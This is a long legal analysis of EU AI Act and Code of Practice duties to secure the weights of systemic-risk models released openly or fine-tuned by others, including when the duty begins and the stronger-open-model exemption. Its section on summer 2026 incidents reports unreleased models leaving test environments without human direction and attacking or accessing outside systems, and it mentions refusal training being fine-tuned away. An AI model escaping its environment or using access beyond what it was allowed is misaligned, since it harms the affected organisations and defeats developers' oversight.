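# Securing the weights of systemic-risk AI models that are released openly or fine-tuned by others: duties under the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

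## What the law requires and whom it binds

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Developers of the most capable of these models have extra duties, because failure or misuse of such a model could cause harm across the EU market. One of these duties is to protect the model against theft and leakage.

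The Act also leaves the same developers free to publish their models for anyone to download. A company may therefore have to keep a set of files under strict access control in March and may lawfully post the same files on a public website in April. A close reading of the duty resolves most of this apparent contradiction, but practical questions remain about how long the files must be protected, how strict the protection must be, and who takes over the duty when other people change the model.

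### Weights, open release and fine-tuning

A model's weights, which EU documents often call "parameters", are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and together with a description of the model's architecture they are, for practical purposes, the model. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it without the developer's knowledge or consent.

In an open-weight release, the developer posts the weights where anyone can download them. Developers that instead keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send queries can watch for misuse and cut off access. A developer that has published the weights cannot monitor or block use of the downloaded copies, and cannot recall them. The term "open-weight" refers only to the availability of the weights. Some open-weight models have a permissive open-source licence, while others have a licence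 that restricts what users may do.

Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on new data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune an open model on clinical notes, and someone else might fine-tune the same model until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. When the person fine-tuning a model is not its original developer, the Commission's rough test for who is legally responsible for the result is whether the change took more than a third of the original training compute.

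### The security duty

Article 55(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The provider is whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission counts downloads as a way of doing this, along with cloud services, programming interfaces and integration into apps. A company that gives its weights away is therefore a provider too.

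Article 55 does not list controls or describe the attacker that an "adequate" defence has to stop. Recital 115 gives some of that detail. A recital is part of the preamble to an EU law; it guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. According to the official text on the European Commission's *Recital 115* page, providers should take account of accidental model leakage, unauthorised releases, cyberattacks, unauthorised access, theft and "circumvention of safety measures". The weights come first in the list of things it suggests securing, followed by algorithms, servers and data sets. The methods range from internal security policies to physical access controls, "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". Protection should run, "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle".

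Nearly every event the recital lists involves the weights, or access to them, getting out without the provider's decision. A release that the provider has chosen is not an "unauthorised release", so publication does not by itself breach the security duty. Article 55(1)(b) applies instead, and it requires the provider to assess and mitigate the systemic risks that may come from placing the model on the market. The recital's words "if appropriate" also leave room for protection to stop at some point in a model's life, and the obvious candidate is the day on which anyone can download the weights.

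Circumvention of safety measures is the item that fits badly. A person who downloads a model can fine-tune away its refusals on a private machine without attacking the provider, so the provider's access controls cannot prevent this. For an open-weight model, this risk is better addressed when the provider decides whether to publish and chooses safety measures that might still work after publication.

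### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

These duties apply only to models classified as having systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It also qualifies if the Commission designates it as equivalent to a model with such capabilities, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Act's scientific panel.

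Because capability is hard to measure, under the first route the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single arithmetic step. The Commission's indicative threshold for being a general-purpose model at all is a hundred times lower, at 10^23 FLOP, which it associates with models of about one billion parameters trained on large data sets.

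The Commission has to adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it, for instance because algorithms have become more efficient. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which is current to 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25. To change it, the Commission would have to adopt a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. The European Parliament and the Council of member states would normally have three months to object, so a change would come with some warning.

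According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest within two weeks after the model meets the condition for systemic risk "or it becomes known that it will be met". The quoted words matter for large training runs, where the developer knows the compute budget before the run starts. If the provider doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission may still designate a model that it discovers for itself.

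When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class because, despite the compute spent on it, it falls short of the most advanced models. The timing works against the provider. Suppose a model passes 10^25 FLOP on 1 March, the provider notifies and objects on 15 March, and the Commission decides on 1 June. If the Commission rejects the objection, the obligations have applied since 1 March, according to the FAQ on its guidelines. If it accepts the objection, they end only when it informs the provider on 1 June. A provider that left its weights poorly protected in the meantime would be exposed to enforcement either way (leaving aside the dispute over whether the duty can apply to a model that is not yet on the market).

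The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. An older Commission Q&A lists criteria such as evaluations of the model's capabilities, its number of users, its scalability and its access to tools. A small but unusually capable open model could therefore be designated. The provider of a large model that has fallen behind the frontier, by contrast, has an interest in rebutting its classification. A successful rebuttal would benefit the provider more than an exemption from the security rules alone, because it would end every obligation under Article 55.

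### Why an open-source licence does not help

The Act favours open-source developers, but less than it may appear to. Articles 53(2) and 54(6) excuse some of them from writing technical documentation for the authorities, from preparing documentation for companies that build on the model, and, if they are based outside the EU, from appointing a representative inside it. To qualify, the developer must make the weights, the architecture and usage information public, and must use a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution without monetisation, a condition that many open-weight models would not meet.

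Neither exemption removes any security duty, even for a model whose open-source licence fully qualifies, because both leave Article 55 in place. Both exemptions also end once a model counts as a systemic-risk model. The Commission's FAQ states that an open-source licence does not relieve the provider of such a model of any obligation.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
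|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Waived | Applies |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Waived | Applies |
| EU representative, for providers based elsewhere | Waived | Applies |
| Copyright policy | Applies | Applies |
| Public summary of training content | Applies | Applies |
| Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity (Article 55) | Does not arise | Applies |

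Article 2(6) contains a separate exemption for models whose sole purpose is scientific research and development, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended Act. A company that posts weights for anyone to use in products would have trouble qualifying.

### The Act, the Guidelines and the Code

Everything so far comes from the Act and the Commission's interpretation of it. Providers have to look to two other documents to learn what "adequate" protection means in practice, and neither has the Act's legal force.

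The first is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They cover when a model counts as general-purpose, who its provider is, and when someone who modifies it becomes a provider. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so providers have good reason to follow them unless a court disagrees.

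The other is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, whose Safety and Security chapter contains the detail on protecting weights. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society and governments. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission says in its Q&A on the Code that the Code creates no obligations of its own and only offers a way to show compliance with the Act's obligations. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have both confirmed that the Code is adequate for that purpose.

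Although the Code is adequate, its stated objectives include the recognition that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act (final text reproduced in Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition). EU law gives stronger protection to a provider that complies with a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. That provider enjoys a presumption of conformity as far as the standard covers the obligation. Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on a code until such a standard appears, but the code does not give them this presumption.

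The only legislative change to this part of the Act came in July 2026, when the EU adopted the "Digital Omnibus on AI", the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Omnibus is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not postpone the rules on general-purpose models in Chapter V. In that chapter it replaced only Article 56(6), removing the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through an implementing act, and left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. According to Recital 41 of the Omnibus, formal approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, but Recital 41 treats an assessment of adequacy as enough.

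These differences in rank matter because the Code contains two rules for open models that have no counterpart in the Act. Both are in Commitment 6, on security mitigations, which has three working parts:

- **The duty.** Signatories commit to "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection for their models and their physical infrastructure" over the whole model lifecycle. The aim is to keep the systemic risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" at an acceptable level.
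- **The exemption.** A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can already download.
- **The end point.** Signatories keep a model's protections in place "until its parameters are made publicly available for download or securely deleted".

The duty closely follows Article 55(1)(d) and the recital but omits the recital's "if appropriate". It makes up for that omission by ending once the public can download the weights. This end point is the clearest confirmation that the drafters saw protecting and publishing the weights as successive stages in a model's life. Both the exemption and the end point depend on whether the public can download the weights, so a restrictive licence does not stop an open-weight model from qualifying for either.

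The end point would probably survive a legal challenge even though Article 55 does not mention one, because it is hard to see what a court would want a provider to protect once copies of the weights are on thousands of machines. The exemption is more open to challenge because it frees a provider from Commitment 6 while its own weights are still secret, based on a comparison with someone else's model that is itself difficult to make. Article 55(1)(d) requires adequate protection for every systemic-risk model, without exception. The best defence is that "adequate" depends on risk, and that the theft of a model adds little risk when the thief could have downloaded a better one. That is a reasonable reading of the Act, but the Court of Justice is not bound by the Code and could reject it.

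### Who has signed, and what the others must show

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026, the list on the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page had 21 names, with a warning that some signatories may not appear immediately. It includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but that chapter contains Commitment 6, so xAI has made the same commitment on protecting weights as the other signatories.

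Several of these signatories, including Mistral AI, Google, IBM and OpenAI, have published model weights as well as selling access. But some of the best-known developers of open-weight models are not on the list, including Meta in the United States and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. The rules bind any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is established. Whether each of these absent developers currently has a systemic-risk model on that market depends on how its models are classified.

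Under Article 55(2), a provider that has not signed the Code must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. In practice, it has to choose its own security measures, persuade the Commission that they set an adequate standard, and show that it meets that standard. With a signatory, the Commission concentrates on whether the company is keeping its commitments under the Code.

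A publisher of weights that has not signed the Code cannot invoke the end point or the exemption in Commitment 6, because it never took on that commitment. It can still make the same arguments from the Act. It could cite the recital's "if appropriate" to justify ending protection on the day of release, and "the risks involved" to justify guarding a weaker model less strictly. The Commission has already accepted the Code as adequate, so it would find it awkward to reject the same reasoning from a non-signatory. A non-signatory that wanted to be safe could do what the Code prescribes and submit that as its alternative means of compliance.

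Some evidence suggests that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, judges all providers by the Code, including those that have not signed it. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Office as expecting providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the authorities, so this is a practitioner's impression from direct dealings with the Office, not official policy.

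### Enforcement

The obligations applied from 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them, and the AI Office promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reported the next day in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage therefore sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. Refusing an information request is itself an offence.

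The AI Office used the new powers within weeks, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. It put additional questions on Article 55 to the providers of systemic-risk models. Security was among the subjects. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know whether the laboratories had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, to prevent "humans or AI" from stealing them. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests came a few weeks after a series of widely reported security incidents at large AI laboratories.

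Virkkunen did not name the recipients. They included some developers of "the most advanced" models but not every provider, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether they had heard from the Commission. So it is not publicly known whether any developer of open-weight models has had to explain how it protects weights before release.

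If a company ignores a request, the Commission can issue a second one and then fine the company for failing to reply. It can also evaluate the model or require specific measures, with a fine for the underlying breach as the last resort. The Commission may also receive information through the AI Office, which has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. The whistleblower tool may be the most important of these for this duty, because outsiders can often learn how a laboratory stores its weights only from its staff.

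A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the 2026 amendments did not change that deadline. If a systemic-risk model is available only through the provider's own servers, the provider must bring its protection of the weights up to standard by then. If the provider published the weights before August 2025, they can no longer be kept secret, but the provider must still meet the other Article 55 duties by the 2027 deadline, which are evaluation, risk mitigation and the reporting of serious incidents.

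## When the duty begins: weights that are not yet on the market

Whether the Act applies before a model is placed on the market matters more to publishers of open weights than to other developers. The Code's security commitment ends when anyone can download the weights. If the duty started only with market placement, it would start and end on the day of the upload for a company that publishes straight after training, and that company would never have to protect its weights. The developer of a closed model would still have to protect its weights for years after release.

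The period before release can be long. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*). An open-weight developer may also spend months on fine-tuning and testing after the main training run. A thief who copied the weights early in that period might get a model with most of its final abilities and none of its refusal training.

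### The case that the Act already applies

Article 55 does not say when the security duty begins, so the argument starts from the recitals. Under recital 114, providers should evaluate a systemic-risk model, in particular before first placing it on the market, and should take measures against its risks along its entire lifecycle. Recital 115 has similar wording on cybersecurity, with the qualifier "if appropriate". The evaluation duty must therefore begin before the model is placed on the market. Article 55 lists evaluation and cybersecurity side by side and imposes both on the same providers, so it would be odd if the cybersecurity duty began months later.

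Under paragraphs 22 and 23 of the Guidelines, which the European Commission published on 18 July 2025, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the long main run in which the model acquires its general abilities. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission confirmed this reading in September 2026, when it told Tech Policy Press that the obligations apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement".

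The argument has a basis in Article 52(1) of the Act, which requires "the relevant provider" to notify within two weeks. Under both recital 112 and the Guidelines (paragraphs 26 and 30), a notification may be due before training ends. If a company can owe a notification as a "provider" while its model is still in training, it can presumably owe other provider duties then too.

Signatories of the Code have less room to argue that protection can wait until release. They commit to protecting their models along the entire lifecycle, and a recital of the Code, which Pistillo quotes, expressly includes development before a model is on the market. Measure 4.2 also commits them to proceed with development only if they have found the model's systemic risks acceptable. A signatory that left its weights unguarded until release would break its commitment. But the Code creates no obligations of its own,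 so the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act to fine that signatory.

### The case that the duty waits for the upload

The strongest text against applying the duty before a model is on the market is the definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63), which excludes AI models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model outside the definition cannot be a general-purpose model with systemic risk, so Article 55 would not apply to it. The definition of "provider" in Article 3(3) also supports this reading, because it covers someone who develops a model "and places it on the market".

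In a Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), Zhang Ying reads these provisions together with the definition of market placement. On this reading, the duties in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models, including cybersecurity, apply only once someone has put the model on the market. Zhang concedes that there is real room for another interpretation, but sees a structural gap. In Zhang's account, the legislators had a finished product in mind, whereas frontier developers keep upgrading existing models, and a model can be dangerous well before its developer calls it finished.

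Article 2(8) supports the same conclusion. In the text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" regarding AI models before someone places them on the market or puts them into service. Recital 97 adds that the obligations for providers of general-purpose models should apply once the models are on the market.

The word "provider" is weaker support than it seems for the narrow reading, on which the duty begins only when a model is placed on the market. Article 54(1) requires "providers" from outside the EU to appoint a representative before they place a general-purpose model on the EU market, so the Act uses the word for companies that have not yet placed anything on the market but intend to. A defender of the narrow reading can reply that the legislators wrote "prior to" where they wanted a duty to start before market placement,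 and that Article 55 does not contain those words.

The research exclusion is harder to overcome, but it has limits. According to Recital 97, it covers models used before market placement for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. That fits a model still in training, but it fits less well once training and testing are over and the finished weights sit on a server for six weeks awaiting a launch date. Storing a finished product is hardly a development activity under Article 2(8) either. The recital also says that the exclusion does not affect the obligation to comply when a model later goes on the market.

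One way to reconcile the two sides is to treat the duty as enforceable only from market placement but as reaching back to the start of the lifecycle. Once a company published the weights, the AI Office could ask how it had protected them since pre-training began. This would give the lifecycle language some effect without binding companies that never release anything. But a company cannot go back and secure weights that have already been stolen, and a court might refuse to uphold a fine for conduct that breached no duty when it occurred. This reading would also fail where it is most needed, because a developer that cancelled its release after a theft would never become a provider.

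The text alone thus supports a security duty least at the start of pre-training and most in the last weeks before the upload. The early gap matters less because the weights are close to random when a run begins and become worth stealing only as training proceeds.

### When staff start using the model

The duty may begin earlier if a developer uses the model internally. Many developers use a new model for their own coding or research before they release it. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research (which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour), treats this internal use as a separate question from the duties that precede an ordinary release. A model used internally may never reach the public, so the case for applying the Act to it cannot depend on a later release.

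The argument for including such models rests on recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. Apollo Research argues that internal deployment at frontier developers normally meets this description, because staff work with a model through a system that gives it tools and permissions. The model would then legally be on the market from the day staff began using it this way, even if its weights had not left the company.

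Under this reading, the duty begins later than under the Commission's. According to Apollo Research, Article 2(8) covers the time before any deployment, internal or external, so pre-training and later training that improves the base model both fall outside the Act. This reading also leaves a geographical gap, because the definition refers to own use "in the Union". A developer whose staff use the model only in California or Hangzhou could argue that it has put nothing into service in the EU.

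Recital 97 makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence largely removes this exception for systemic-risk models, which should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. But the sentence after that restates the research exclusion, so a developer can still argue that its engineers were using the model only to test and improve it. During an internal trial, that may be hard to disprove. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that the Act doesn't cover a model kept in-house.

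### The incidents of summer 2026

These questions were fairly theoretical until July 2026. That month, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked systems of Hugging Face, the platform on which many developers publish their weights (MLex, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. In September, Google reported a similar case involving three companies. None of these incidents was a theft of the developer's weights, but they raised the same legal question because the models were still being tested.

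The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic by 31 July, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The general requests for information followed in late August. On 9 October, Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel that one subject of these requests was security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

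Lawyers and lawmakers had been publicly disputing the Act's scope since at least early September. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient and had sent them requests for information, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

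Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He also thought it a stretch to treat an agent's escape during development as putting it into service. An unnamed Commission official said "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and then affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

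That position is narrower than the one the Commission gave Tech Policy Press a month before, when it said the obligations begin at the start of pre-training. It also differs from what the Commission told MLex in early September, when it said that internal use, including this kind of testing, might count as market placement and would be judged case by case. The three statements are compatible if the official was describing enforcement priorities and the other two described the law. A developer planning its security budget would still reach different conclusions depending on which statement it relied on. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that case-by-case assessment "is not enough for legal certainty".

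The official's test could leave the AI Office unable to act against a laboratory with poor security until harm had occurred. A theft during training might never affect the EU market, or might affect it only when a criminal group used the copy a year later. The comparison with an escaped virus would cover stolen weights used in the EU, but a theft is still hard to describe as the developer "placing" its model on the market, since the definition requires a supply in the course of a commercial activity. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation", and pointed to a parallel in EU product liability law, where a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asked whether regulators should accept that defence or look at what the provider had done to prevent the loss.

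The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exception probably does not solve the problem. The Act defines such testing as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. That describes a planned trial. It fits an accidental escape poorly and does not fit a theft of weights at all. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, told MLex that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. His argument is persuasive as a statement of purpose, but the Act's text gives it limited support.

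Some of the Act's duties already seem to apply during testing. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report required under the Act. The report concerned an incident in May, when models under test reached RubyGems, a public library of software packages. Article 55 contains both the duty to report serious incidents and the cybersecurity duty, so if the first applies to a model under test, there is little reason to think the second does not.

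*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing both companies' replies. A finding against OpenAI would matter a good deal to publishers of open weights, because OpenAI attributed the broadest confirmed role in its incident to a research model meant only for internal use, and a model already scheduled for publication is an easier case for the Commission. A finding that the Act does not cover OpenAI's model would leave open whether it covers a model scheduled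 for publication.

### A timeline for one release

Suppose a French company has signed the Code and plans to publish its first systemic-risk model on 1 September 2027. It expects pre-training to use 3 × 10^25 FLOP, spread evenly over 90 days.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Certain | Disputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 January | The company estimates its compute and commits to the run | Two weeks to notify the Commission | – |
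| 22 January | It notifies the Commission | Notification, due by 25 January | – |
| 1 February | Pre-training starts | Code commitment to protect the weights | Whether Article 55 applies yet |
| 19 February | It confirms its Framework | Code deadline, four weeks after notification | Whether Article 55 applies yet |
| 3 March | Training compute passes 10^25 FLOP | Code commitments continue | Whether the presumption of systemic risk triggers Article 55 before market placement |
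| 2 May | Pre-training ends; fine-tuning and testing follow | Code commitments continue | Whether the research exclusion still applies |
| 17 May | Staff in Paris start using the model for everyday coding | Code commitments continue | Whether internal use counts as market placement |
| 27 August | It completes its Model Report and sends it to the AI Office | Code commitment to report before market placement | Whether Article 55 applies to the finished weights |
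| 1 September | It uploads the weights | All Article 55 duties apply; under the Code, protection of these weights ends | – |

The Framework in the fourth row is the document in which a signatory sets out how it manages systemic risk. The Code requires the signatory to confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. Here those deadlines fall on 19 February and 18 August, so the company has to meet the February one. The market-placement deadline comes first only if the company notifies the Commission less than six weeks before release, which should be rare for a provider that estimated its compute on time.

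Even the notification entries are certain only if Article 52 is read in the ordinary way. Someone who read the research exclusion as broadly as possible could argue that in January there is no general-purpose model to notify. The words "it becomes known that it will be met" would then apply mainly to models already on the market that their providers were training further. That reading is hard to reconcile with Recital 112, and notifying is far less trouble than a dispute about it.

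The position in February is less clear, even for those who accept the Commission's view of the lifecycle. The Commission dates the obligations from the start of pre-training, but the legal presumption of systemic risk depends on compute already used, and the run does not pass 10^25 FLOP until 3 March. For those 30 days the model does not yet meet the threshold, although it will carry systemic risk. A cautious company would still have its controls in place on 1 February, because they are hard to install around a cluster mid-run.

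If the company had not signed the Code, the "certain" column would lose its entries on the Framework, the Model Report and the commitment to protect the weights, leaving it almost empty for the period between notification and upload. The company could wait for the Court of Justice to settle the question, but if it lost, it could not go back and protect the weights for the months it had missed.

### API first, or abroad first

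Many developers first sell access to a model through a programming interface (API) and publish the weights later. Suppose the French company opens its API to European customers on 1 June and uploads the weights on 1 September. It places the model on the market on 1 June. From then on it is a provider on any reading of the Act, so it must protect the weights for the three months before it publishes them, even though it plans to release them. The Model Report must also be ready before 1 June.

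A Chinese or American company that posts weights on a site open to European users would normally be placing the model on the EU market. A notice on the page saying the model is "not for EU use" might change that. Under the Guidelines, if the original developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a system and places that system on the EU market becomes the model's provider instead.

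Suppose an American developer publishes its weights in the United States on 1 June, blocks European users, and lifts the block on 1 September. The Code's duty to protect weights ends when they are "publicly available for download", and the Code does not specify where. By the time the model reaches the EU market, copies are already circulating and the weights are no longer secret. The developer would still owe evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reporting from September. If it had instead given the weights in June only to a few selected partners under contract, the public could not have downloaded them, and the duty to protect them would continue until the public release.

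## Checking whether a stronger open model removes the duty

A signatory may be free to stop guarding a model's weights before publishing them if another company has already published a stronger model. The official text of the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, exempts a model from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that the public can download. The signatory decides whether the exemption applies without needing the AI Office's approval, but the Office can later ask for the reasoning and disagree with it. The Commitment doesn't specify how to compare the models' capabilities.

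Systemic-risk models are supposed to match the most advanced models, but the compute presumption also covers large models that have fallen behind, and these could qualify for the exemption. In a statement that Zacherl reproduces, the chairs of the drafting groups wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. A provider of a model that has fallen behind could contest its classification, and until it succeeds, the exemption may at least relieve it of Commitment 6.

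### The words of the exemption

A model that equals the best open model is not "inferior" to it, so a tie leaves the duty in place. But there is no minimum gap, so a model that is really one point behind is literally inferior. Comparing language versions, as EU courts often do when a word in a legal text is unclear, won't help here because the Code is officially published only in English, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

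"Capabilities" is the hardest word to interpret. It could mean overall ability, so that a model behind the open model on most tests is exempt even if it leads on a few. Appendix 2 of the Code also compares models, but specifies that the comparison applies "with regard to a systemic risk". Commitment 6 omits those words, which supports the overall-ability reading.

The Code's purpose supports comparing the models risk by risk. In its recitals, signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and Commitment 6 is meant to keep the risks from theft and leakage acceptable. If a stolen model would be a better hacking tool than anything a criminal could download, its theft adds risk, even if the model is poor at mathematics. This seems the better reading, and a cautious signatory should satisfy it. It doesn't require the open model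 to be better at everything, because a the signatory's model adds no systemic risk by being better at translating poetry, for example. The comparison should at least cover the four risks that the Code specifies for every systemic-risk model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

"At least one model" means that a single open model has to be stronger. Suppose a company's model is weaker than open model A in biology but stronger in hacking, and weaker than open model B in hacking but stronger in biology. A thief who can download both open models would gain little from stealing the company's. But on a risk-by-risk reading, the company's model is not inferior to either of them, and the text doesn't let the company combine the two.

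The Code's glossary also defines "model" as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, which limits the open models a company can use for comparison. An efficient open model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP counts only if its capabilities or a Commission designation put it in the systemic-risk class. If neither does, the exemption, read literally, does not apply even when the open model is stronger. The company could then argue more strongly that its own model should not be in the class either, because it is weaker than a model without systemic risk.

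"Publicly available for download" excludes models that people can only query. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Until the weights were available for download, no other company could use the model as a comparator, however well it scored. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paraphrases the condition in a framework template as an open-weight model "available on the market". The Code's wording is broader because it doesn't depend on how or where the weights became public.

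### Making the comparison

The company first has to decide which versions to compare. Under the glossary, "model" in a comparison under Commitment 6 means a single version, so the company cannot combine the coding score of one version of the open model with the biology score of another. The rule also applies to the company's own model. The company may have a base model, the version it plans to release, and a "helpful-only" version without refusal training, which its evaluators use to measure capabilities, and one of these might be exempt while another is not.

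The Code doesn't prescribe which version to test. Testing the strongest version for each risk is prudent, because a thief inside the network can take whichever is most useful. Exempting the release version helps little if the helpful-only version is on the same servers and still needs protection.

A model with refusal training may score badly on a hacking test because it declines tasks it could do. If the company compares this version with an open model that has no refusals, its own model will look weaker than it is. A helpful-only version is fairly compared with an open model whose refusals have been removed. Such "abliterated" models are easy to find, and hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss have appeared since its release, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. A version someone else has posted is also safer evidence than one the company modifies in-house,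 because only the posted version is available for download.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks and concluded that the result was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing open or closed models. To support the exemption, a comparison like this would have to cover only open models and show that the new model is less capable, which is a stricter test than showing that it is not substantially more dangerous.

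Commitment 6 names no benchmarks, so choosing them requires judgment. General tests of reasoning and coding are a sensible start, along with at least one test for each specified risk. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against measuring all models with one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits models from a particular period. For example, if both models score 97% on an old test, the result cannot show which is inferior.

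The next step is elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability, for instance by giving it tools, more computing time or extra fine-tuning. Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation when a signatory evaluates its own model in the full risk assessment. The signatory must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. But the full assessment is due only before the model is placed on the market, and the lighter evaluations during development need not meet that standard. A company that claims the exemption two months before release may therefore be relying on these lighter evaluations, which are its weakest evidence.

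No rule governs how a company should elicit the capabilities of the open model it compares with its own. Giving both models the same tools and effort is prudent, but underestimating its own model is the more serious mistake, because the company would then leave dangerous weights unprotected, whereas underestimating the open model would lead it to guard its own weights unnecessarily.

Measurement error matters because the rule sets no minimum gap between the two models. Suppose a company's model solves 52 of 100 tasks and the open model solves 58. If the tasks are a random sample and the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.52 × 0.48/100 + 0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 7 percentage points, so the six-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 tasks and the same percentages, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points, and the gap is probably real. The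 Code requires a safety margin when a signatory decides whether a model's overall risks are acceptable, but not for this comparison. Without a margin, a company could lose the exemption because a repeat of the same test gave a slightly different result.

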